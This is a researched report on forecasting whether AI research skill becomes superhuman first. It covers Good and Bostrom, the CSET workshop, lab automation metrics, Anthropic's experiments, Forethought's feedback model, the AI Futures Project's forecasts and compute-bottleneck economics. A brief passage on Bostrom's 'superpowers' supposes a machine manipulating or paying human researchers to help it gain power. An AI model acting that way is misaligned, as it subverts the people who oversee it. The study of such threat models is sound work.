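# Leading indicators for whether AI research skill will become superhuman first and drive everything else

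## What a research-first trajectory is and what counts as evidence for it

On a research-first trajectory, artificial intelligence (AI) becomes superhuman at AI research before it becomes superhuman at other skills that confer power, such as persuasion, hacking or running companies, and its research skill then speeds up its progress in those other skills. Some forecasters expect this. Others think that a shortage of computing power will hold AI research back however able the researchers are, or that AI will become superhuman at other skills just as soon. The dispute matters because on a research-first trajectory the largest changes would start inside a few companies, and the public might see little of them until late.

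### Good and Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

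Good's machine would set off an intelligence explosion only if machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. That is an empirical question, which his definition doesn't settle. His argument also doesn't address which skills become superhuman first, because his machine surpasses people at everything from the start, including designing machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the question of which skills come first in *Superintelligence* (2014), which credited Good as perhaps the first to state the essentials of the scenario. Bostrom allowed for machines with very uneven skills. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he listed six "superpowers": intelligence amplification (skill at improving one's own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and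 economic productivity. To have a superpower, a machine had to exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A machine can use intelligence amplification to obtain the other superpowers. For example, a system with strong AI research skills but no social skills might build itself social skills. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a system able to learn has all other intellectual abilities within its "indirect reach".

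Readers of the chapter raised objections that still define the dispute. One commenter under *Superintelligence 8* doubted that amplification was the only superpower that would suffice for a takeoff, because a machine skilled at social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it, and one that could hack or trade could pay them. Another thought that a self-improving system would sensibly put off learning most things until its design had settled, since each redesign might wipe out what it had learnt. This suggests that research skill would come first, but the same commenter added that the remaining skills would then need trial and error and access to secret information, which suggests that they would not follow quickly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power at all. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's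 relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked why it should not be like an elephant's relation to a mouse instead.

### Three claims in one forecast

The research-first forecast combines three claims. The order claim is that AI research skill pulls ahead of other power-relevant skills. The feedback claim is that AI doing AI research makes AI progress substantially and increasingly faster. The carry-over claim is that faster AI progress soon produces the other power-relevant skills. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and people who argue about the forecast often have only one in mind.

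The order claim would be true and the feedback claim false if AI systems outdid every human at AI research, but each further advance required so much more effort and computing power that progress never sped up. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this a "fizzle". The report presents the findings of a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The reverse is also possible. Good's machine is superhuman at everything at once, so research skill never comes first, but the feedback still occurs.

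Carry-over concerns what faster progress leads to, regardless of who causes it. If companies doubled their spending on chips while people went on doing all the important research, the resulting models might quickly become excellent at persuasion and medicine. The carry-over claim would then be true even though AI had done none of the important research. The claim could also be false even if the order and feedback claims are true. Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about carry-over. Some thought it self-evident that a system able to automate AI research would succeed at most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of data from each new field, which AI companies have for their own research but lack for farming or manufacturing.

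Toner and colleagues trace the split to how little data a system needs to learn a new task (its sample efficiency) and how far a field depends on serial experiments, where nobody can plan the next trial before seeing the result of the last. A system that learns from little data would quickly carry its abilities over to fields where simulation can replace slow trials. Otherwise, there would be a lag between the automation of laboratories and its effects on the wider world, perhaps long enough for governments to respond.

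A forecast made of several claims is less probable than any one of them. Someone who gives the order claim a probability of 0.7, the feedback claim 0.7 if the order claim holds, and the carry-over claim 0.7 if both hold should give the whole forecast 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Very good news about coding agents might raise the first probability without changing the other two.

### What "automation" covers

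The word "automation" stretches from a chatbot that suggests a hypothesis to a laboratory without people in it, so it helps to tie it to particular work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research and development (R&D) into four stages:

1. Choosing ideas. Researchers think up possible improvements or explanations and decide which deserve a test.
2. Designing experiments. Much of this is writing and debugging code, along with generating or collecting datasets.
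3. Running experiments. For a large training run this means spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure and sometimes intervening on the fly.
4. Analysing results, from which new ideas come.

Chan and colleagues define AI R&D automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of this pipeline. Toner and colleagues define it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. An AI tool that writes half of a laboratory's code without making its research any faster is therefore automation under the first definition but not the second. The first is more useful here because the feedback claim is about whether automation speeds up research, and a definition should not settle that question.

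The stages also differ in difficulty. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through conducting experiments and then ideation, to strategy and leadership at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark (a standard test of AI performance) for ideation or for strategy. Chan and colleagues do cite some evidence about ideas, a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one. A system that writes code better than any human would still be well short of superhuman at AI research, because engineering is only the lowest stage.

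### When evidence arrives and how much it weighs

A leading indicator changes before the event it helps predict, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Benchmarks can lead, because a system must be able to do a task before anyone delegates it. Information about how companies use AI in their own research tends to lag, but it concerns real work, which benchmarks resemble only loosely. Hiring may lag badly because, as Toner and colleagues point out, AI that takes over research quickly could sideline human staff before firms change whom they hire and fire. Even benchmarks may provide little warning, since evidence about the top of the ladder may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, Toner and colleagues suggest timing how long AI systems take to climb from each rung to the next.

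How much an observation should change anyone's mind is a separate matter, and Good's own field supplies the tool for it. He was a Bayesian statistician: he held that one starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. According to an article on Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because from zero no evidence could have moved him. The measure of evidence in this approach is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one forecast divided by its probability under a rival. The rule for revising is

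new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone considers the research-first forecast and a rival equally likely, then sees scores on coding benchmarks keep rising. If this had a probability of 0.9 under the research-first forecast and 0.8 under the rival, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 1, and the probability of the research-first forecast rises only from 50% to about 53%. Suppose instead that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance starts to fall twice as fast as before, in a year when companies have no more computing power for experiments than they had the year before. If that had a probability of 0.6 under the research-first forecast and 0.15 under the rival, the ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. The probabilities in both examples are illustrative.

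A stall in the scores would have been stronger evidence than their rise. The probability of a stall was 0.1 under the research-first forecast and 0.2 under the rival, so a stall would have cut the odds of the research-first forecast to 1 to 2. When both forecasts expect an event, it is worth watching mainly because it might not happen.

Weak evidence adds up slowly. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together bring even odds to about 3.2 to 1, still short of the odds after the single strong observation. Observations in this field are also rarely independent. Two benchmarks made of similar coding problems will rise together under almost any forecast, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

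The strength of the evidence also depends on which forecasts are being compared. Rapid gains in AI coding are strong evidence against a forecast that AI will stall, but very weak evidence against a forecast that all abilities will improve together, because that forecast also predicts them. Evidence that research skill will become superhuman first has to show it gaining on persuasion, strategy or hacking by some common measure. When the evidence comes from an AI company, the relevant probability is how likely the company would be to publish the result under each forecast. Chan and colleagues expect firms to share strong results willingly, for marketing and recruitment, and warn that they may leave out weak ones. A flattering figure in a company's announcement is therefore likely under nearly every forecast.

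### Earlier lists of indicators

Steve Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI and later helped organise the CSET workshop, published one of the earlier lists of indicators in a 2025 post, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. He wrote out the slowest and fastest scenarios he could defend and looked for where they diverged.

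In his slow scenario, AI keeps improving at well-defined tasks with clear right answers, but the messier parts of the work limit how much this helps. AI only doubles the speed of people looking for the next breakthrough, and the world in 2035 is recognisably the same. In the fast scenario, AI tools make AI researchers more productive, the gains compound, and most innovation eventually comes from AI. Even in that scenario, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a run of luck.

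The public signs of the fast scenario, on Newman's list, included:

- progress in reasoning that extends beyond mathematics and code to questions without clear right answers
- agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) that stay coherent for hours and resist scams
- people finding it worth the wait and the cost to give AI longer and longer tasks
- adoption beyond the enthusiasts
- spending on data centres that keeps growing geometrically
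- about one breakthrough a year as large as the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer

These are signs of fast AI progress in general. Most would be about as likely if AI improved evenly across the board as on a research-first trajectory, so they are weak evidence for the order claim. The missing evidence is how far AI is accelerating AI R&D. Newman called this probably the most important question, but he was not sure that anyone outside the leading laboratories would be able to see it. His fast scenario includes an "awkward intermediate period" that resembles the order claim, with AI far beyond people at bounded mathematics and coding problems. But in that period AI still cannot set a research agenda, and human creativity remains the bottleneck.

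In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics of activity inside AI laboratories. Some concern human oversight of AI research, and ten relate to the extent of automation or the pace of progress. Three of those ten are company accounting measures: the number of researchers, how computing power is used, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. The table lists the other seven and one way each could mislead.

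| Metric | What an observer would measure | Bears on | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Success at tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas to test | Extent and pace | Tests leave out vague goals, long projects and coordination |
| Controlled comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Extent and pace | The gap varies with the skill of the people who take part |
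| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Extent and pace | Gains may come from larger training runs |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own reports of AI use and speed-up, task by task | Extent and pace | Novelty can inflate the estimates |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in launching training runs or dividing up computing power | Extent | Staff may play down how much they relied on AI |
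| Time allocation | Hours spent on research itself and on directing or checking AI | Extent | Company priorities may shift for other reasons |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with how much human approval | Extent | Permission to act is no proof of useful work |

Most of the metrics that bear on pace do so indirectly. Chan and colleagues want research tests and controlled comparisons partly to see whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research, and staff surveys to compare teams. Only compute efficiency tracks the overall rate of progress directly. It is the closest of the seven to a test of the feedback claim, but it cannot show whether AI caused the change. None of the fourteen metrics compares AI's research skill with its other abilities, so they don't test the order claim. They don't test the carry-over claim either, but Toner and colleagues propose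 checking whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, and how well training in simulation works in the real world.

### Why more data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues doubt that measurements will show in advance which of the two camps is right. Workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to systems far beyond human ability or slower progress that levels off while AI still trails people in some key areas. The two groups kept talking past each other because they had different models of research. In some models, each gain in productivity helps produce the next; in others, the tasks AI cannot do limit the total gain; and in others, people keep finding new work that only they can do.

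Each group could explain the other's best evidence within its own view. When the workshop met, leading models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can see that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame the software through which the model works and predict a rapid catch-up once better tools exist. Similarly, one observer may see a growing share of automated tasks as the start of an explosion, while another replies that AI is automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will only reach the next obstacle sooner. The lack of a visible bottleneck so far could mean that none exists or that one has yet to slow progress.

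A forecaster who can accommodate either result has given each about the same probability as the rival has, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 whichever result occurs. Participants at the workshop were still right to want the data, but it will be more informative if forecasters commit to predictions before it arrives. For example, Newman's slow scenario specifies that AI speeds up the people looking for the next breakthrough by a factor of two. A reliable measurement of a factor of five would be very hard to reconcile with that scenario.

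## The case that AI research skill comes first and feeds on itself

Three groups have made much of the public case that AI research skill will become superhuman first and then speed up its own improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, modelled what would happen once AI did all AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and now publishes dated forecasts. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published its own evidence and reasoning in June 2026. All three spend more effort on the second claim than on the first, which is supported mostly by the kind of work AI research involves.

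### Why research skill might come first

A computer can check much of the work in AI research. For example, it can test whether a program works and measure whether a change to the training code makes a run faster. Companies improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, so a model can get almost unlimited practice at tasks a computer can score. Business strategy doesn't allow this kind of practice, because it may take years to learn whether a merger was a good idea, and nobody can run the merger again with one detail changed.

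Feedback on research code is also quick. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a test the company runs on every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Favaro and Clark warn that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and they caution against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all faced the same task.

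Laboratories also use their own tools first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release date. They work on code they know well, so they notice where a model fails, and they are also the people who can train the next one to do better. Laboratories have a strong incentive to build models that are good at AI research, because such models help improve all their future products, while skill at a task like selling insurance helps only with that task. A company that neglects AI research skill may fall behind one that doesn't.

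These reasons separate research from some rival skills better than from others. Hacking is also checkable and quick, since an attack on a test system either works or fails. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The claim that research skill will come before hacking skill must therefore depend on in-house use and incentives. The first two reasons also apply more to engineering than to the higher stages of research, because no test suite can score a decision about what to study next.

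### Whether engineering skill is enough

Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, say that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but they concede that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. They answer the objection that choosing problems matters most by arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that.

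They add that progress could compound even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because each person would direct far more work. Eth and Davidson give a way to quantify this. If AI could do 95% of research tasks, people could move to the remaining 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human effort. Research would not necessarily go 20 times faster, since experiments still need computing power and some human work is hard to divide. Human review has also been a limit at Anthropic, where it became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

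Favaro and Clark also have some evidence that judgement is improving. They took 129 moments in real research sessions when an Anthropic researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and showed models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This supports improvement between models, provided that the judging Claude was fair to each of them. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because all 129 moments were ones when the researcher had erred. On 127 other moments, where the human choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

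In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

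### Forethought's model of the loop

Good's argument left open whether AI researchers could outpace the growing difficulty of their work. Eth and Davidson take up that question in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all the research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so all progress must come from software, by which they mean algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. They call it a software intelligence explosion if this progress keeps accelerating.

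Automating AI research brings an initial jump in the pace of progress. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected millions within a few years. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and roughly guessed that using the copies as researchers might cut this to a month or two.

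Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the number of AIs doing research grows faster than the number of papers needed to double efficiency again. In a toy example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and the doubling after that takes even longer. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes four, the pace stays the same, because twice as many AIs are writing twice as many papers.

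The general version uses one number, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input (all the research done so far, added up). The steps are:

1. To double software once, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. If r stays constant, each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
3. On fixed chips, doubling software doubles the amount of research that AI does each month.
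4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

With r = 1.2, the factor is 2^(−0.167), or about 0.89, so progress speeds up. With r = 0.8, it is 2^0.25, or about 1.19, so progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month, as Eth and Davidson do in their examples.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
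|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 | 84 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 30, 36, 42, 50, 60 | 24 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 6 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 8 | 3 months |

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. With r = 0.8, software would improve more than a hundredfold in the first year, although each doubling would take longer than the one before. Under the feedback claim, progress becomes both substantially and increasingly faster, but if r were a little below 1, only the first part would be true. Even with r above 1, progress could not keep accelerating forever, because r would fall as software approached physical limits.

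### How large r is

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast research input and software efficiency have grown. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition because it is closest to leading AI systems.

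Extrapolating from these numbers has two problems. Epoch measured research input in image recognition by counting how many people published relevant papers, which is a rough proxy. Computing power also grew throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its best guess to a range of about 0.5 to 2. That range leaves the pace very uncertain, since the table shows a thousandfold gain taking a lifetime at the low end and a season at the high end.

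In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) cite a later estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden of r = 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That estimate counts new abilities as well as efficiency, and is reduced to account for limited experiment compute. Davidson and colleagues see about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would speed up progress. They set aside regulation and other human obstacles, so the actual chance is lower.

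Acceleration is more likely if AI can also improve chips. Davidson and colleagues argue that the r values of separate loops add up, and they think r for chip design is well above 1. They put the probability of acceleration at about 75% with software and chip design together, and about 90% if robots also build the chips. A software loop that stalled could therefore restart later with better hardware. But the loops may also fail together, because r will be low in all of them if extra intelligence helps research very little.

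The claim that AI research skill will carry over to other fields gets less argument than the claim that it will feed on itself. Anthropic expects systems that can fully automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, and thinks robotics might quickly follow. Favaro and Clark also list things that more intelligence can't speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use.

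### From indicators to dates

The AI Futures Project uses current indicator readings to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project bases its forecasts on effective compute, the computing power behind a model adjusted for how good its software is. In August 2026 it began using three indicators, which it calls anchors, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

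**Time horizons.** The group's original method extrapolates models' time horizon, the length of coding task they can complete. But nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will steepen.

**Coding uplift** is the group's favourite anchor. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because growth speeds up as the milestone approaches.

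The starting value is very uncertain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic staff gave 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 4 puts the Automated Coder in September 2027, and one of 1.2 puts it in May 2029. The evidence for the growth rate is also weak. It consists of two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, that summarised their results differently. The first gave a median of 1.25 among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second gave a geometric mean of 4. Taken literally, the surveys imply a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo uses five in deference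 to colleagues who think growth is slower.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's update raised the more basic objection that speeding programmers up, by however much, does not show that AI could work without them. A reply defended the method by arguing that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the size of the speed-up indicates how close AI is to doing the whole job. This is plausible unless some essential task remains out of AI's reach, in which case the speed-up could grow for years while companies still needed their engineers.

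The forecasters fit a curve relating Epoch's capability index to the leading developer's yearly revenue, then guess what that revenue would be once an Automated Coder exists. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 index points. Revenue is easy to count, but it is the least direct of the three anchors because a company can raise it by selling much more of the same ability or by devoting more of its chips to customers.

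All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for every anchor and the anchors share assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Eli Lifland, one of the three forecasters, had already seen the output of the simple uplift model.

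### The latest forecasts and the grading of AI 2027

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. A reader quoting the forecast site under the AI Futures Project's post gave Kokotajlo's median from the uplift anchor as October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. His overall median for top-expert-dominating AI was November 2028. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He thought the model's own figures, 70% and nearly 90%, were too confident. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible,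 without deliberate slowdowns.

Kokotajlo's dates leave little time between an AI that replaces programmers and one that matches top experts at nearly everything. If he is right, there would be perhaps a year in which to observe AI research skill coming first. The same reader noticed that his median for a superhuman AI researcher, December 2028, fell a month after his median for top-expert-dominating AI. Those dates are inconsistent if top-expert-dominating AI must also be superb at research, so one of them probably contains an error or a separate adjustment.

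Lifland told the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the AI 2027 scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team expected gradual improvement in agents in 2025 and 2026, then a sharp change in 2027 as coding agents became good enough to matter. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

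The forecasters convert this pace into a date using the 1.75 years between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that period stretches to 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years and ends in mid-2027. At 60%, it stretches to 2.92 years and ends in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier by one month because of this calculation.

The good overall grade is weaker support for a feedback loop than it looks, because it averages over many measures. Uplift in AI software research, the measure most directly relevant to the feedback claim, has advanced much more slowly relative to the scenario than the others. Part of this shortfall arose because the group lowered its estimate of the initial uplift. The scenario was also wrong about politics, since China had not merged its AI projects as described and a survey showed no rise in public attention to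 AI.

Lifland's forecast remains more cautious than the model's. An earlier version of the model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while he predicted 2030, and he now thinks his date looks better. He still adds time for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Halstead sees preliminary results from P-Zero Research as one reason to expect faster progress. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

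### What the view predicts for 2027

The table states the case as predictions. The uplift figures extend Kokotajlo's medians from August 2026, and the prediction of weeks-long tasks is Anthropic's, if the current trend holds. The other entries follow from the arguments above.

| Indicator | Expected in 2027 | Reading that would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | AI completes tasks that take a person weeks, with coding and research ahead of other fields | Growth slows, or other fields catch up |
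| Work done by internal agents | Agents write and test nearly everything, while people set directions | Success on open-ended work levels off |
| Compute for internal agents | A growing share of chips runs AI researchers | Companies find little use for more agents |
| Hiring | Demand shifts from programmers to people who can direct research | Companies need ever more programmers to supervise agents |
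| Output per researcher | Coding uplift of about 3 in January and 10 by December | Uplift stays near 2 |
| Algorithmic progress | Efficiency doubles clearly faster than every six months | The rate stays the same while uplift multiplies |
| Capability index | Gains exceed the recent 15 points a year | Gains stay at 15 points or fall |

The strongest test combines two rows. If uplift more than tripled during 2027 but algorithmic progress did not speed up at all, researchers would be producing more without advancing the field faster, which would cast serious doubt on the feedback claim. Hiring is a much weaker test, because the definition of an Automated Coder allows a company to keep every engineer until the milestone arrives.

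People who hold this view have named some results that would shift it. Kokotajlo compares events with *AI 2027* and adjusts his dates to the measured pace, so a fall to 60% of the scenario's pace would point to early 2028. Halstead thinks the uplift trend might slow if people could not trust agents' reports and conduct enough to hand over more work. Bad news might also make the forecasters less confident, because later dates would spread the probability over more years, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. Anthropic would look for a bend in its capability curves, and accepts that great research judgement might not come from more computing power and data. Evidence that past software advances depended on growing hardware would lower Forethought's estimate of r. Eth and Davidson want companies to track software progress and report it to trusted outsiders, and suggest that a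 company take special precautions before exceeding, for example, five times the recent pace.

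## The case that compute and experiments will limit the speed-up

Some people expect AI to automate much research work without setting off a runaway acceleration. Research also needs computing power for experiments, new data and human judgement, and they doubt that any amount of AI labour can make up for a shortage of these. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and hardly speed up its research if coding was not the bottleneck.

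The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam holds this view. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but thinks this feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself. Economists who have modelled the question treat it as more open. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but add that it seems to be getting stronger.

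### Amdahl's law

The simplest version of the argument comes from computer engineering. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a share p of the working time goes on tasks that become s times faster. Those tasks now take p/s of the original time, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

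Suppose researchers on a project spend 80% of their time coding and analysing results, and 20% waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 times as long, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/0.2 = 5 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
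|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

An AI that does 95% of the work ten times faster speeds up research more than one that does 80% of it instantly. Amdahl's law therefore limits the speed-up severely only if a sizeable part of the work stays slow, and the law is not evidence that it will.

It also assumes that every project keeps the same mix of work. If code took almost no effort to write, researchers might write much more of it to learn more from each experiment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula that allows for such changes. If people must still do a share 1 − α of the tasks, the formula puts the ceiling on research capacity at 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the people could do alone, even with unlimited computing power for AI. Here σ measures how well extra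 work on one task makes up for too little work on another. At σ = 0 the extra work doesn't help at all, and automating 80% of tasks gives Amdahl's ceiling of 5. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 25, and it rises without limit as σ approaches 1.

### Labour and experiment compute

In the dispute about compute, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour (human or AI) and experiment compute can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies respond by using σ% more compute per worker. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, so plenty of one can replace the other, and complements if σ is below 1, so a shortage of either holds back research as a whole.

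A small example shows why unlimited labour doesn't help much when σ is below 1. Let K be experiment compute and L be labour, both starting at 1 and equally important. With σ = 0.5, the standard formula becomes

research effort = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L).

If L grows while K stays at 1, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays at 0.5. A hundred times more labour raises research effort from 1 to 1.98, and infinite labour raises it to 2. With σ = 1, a hundred times more labour would raise it to 10, and with σ = 2 to about 30.

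Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this formula with the assumption that new ideas get harder or easier to find as algorithms improve. They hold the number of chips fixed and suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find, in which case a constant team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. The more likely result is that research effort reaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so algorithms keep improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that returns to research be high enough, which Forethought expresses as r above 1.

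### What four companies' spending suggests

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, labour and compute are probably substitutes.

The first version of the calculation used the raw quantity of research compute and gave σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its leading models, and gave −0.10. Under the theory, elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

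The results conflict because the price of computing and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. Computing power became cheaper per unit, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting compute for labour. But the leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if labour could not replace those experiments. Which result applies depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of experiments near the scale of the leading models.

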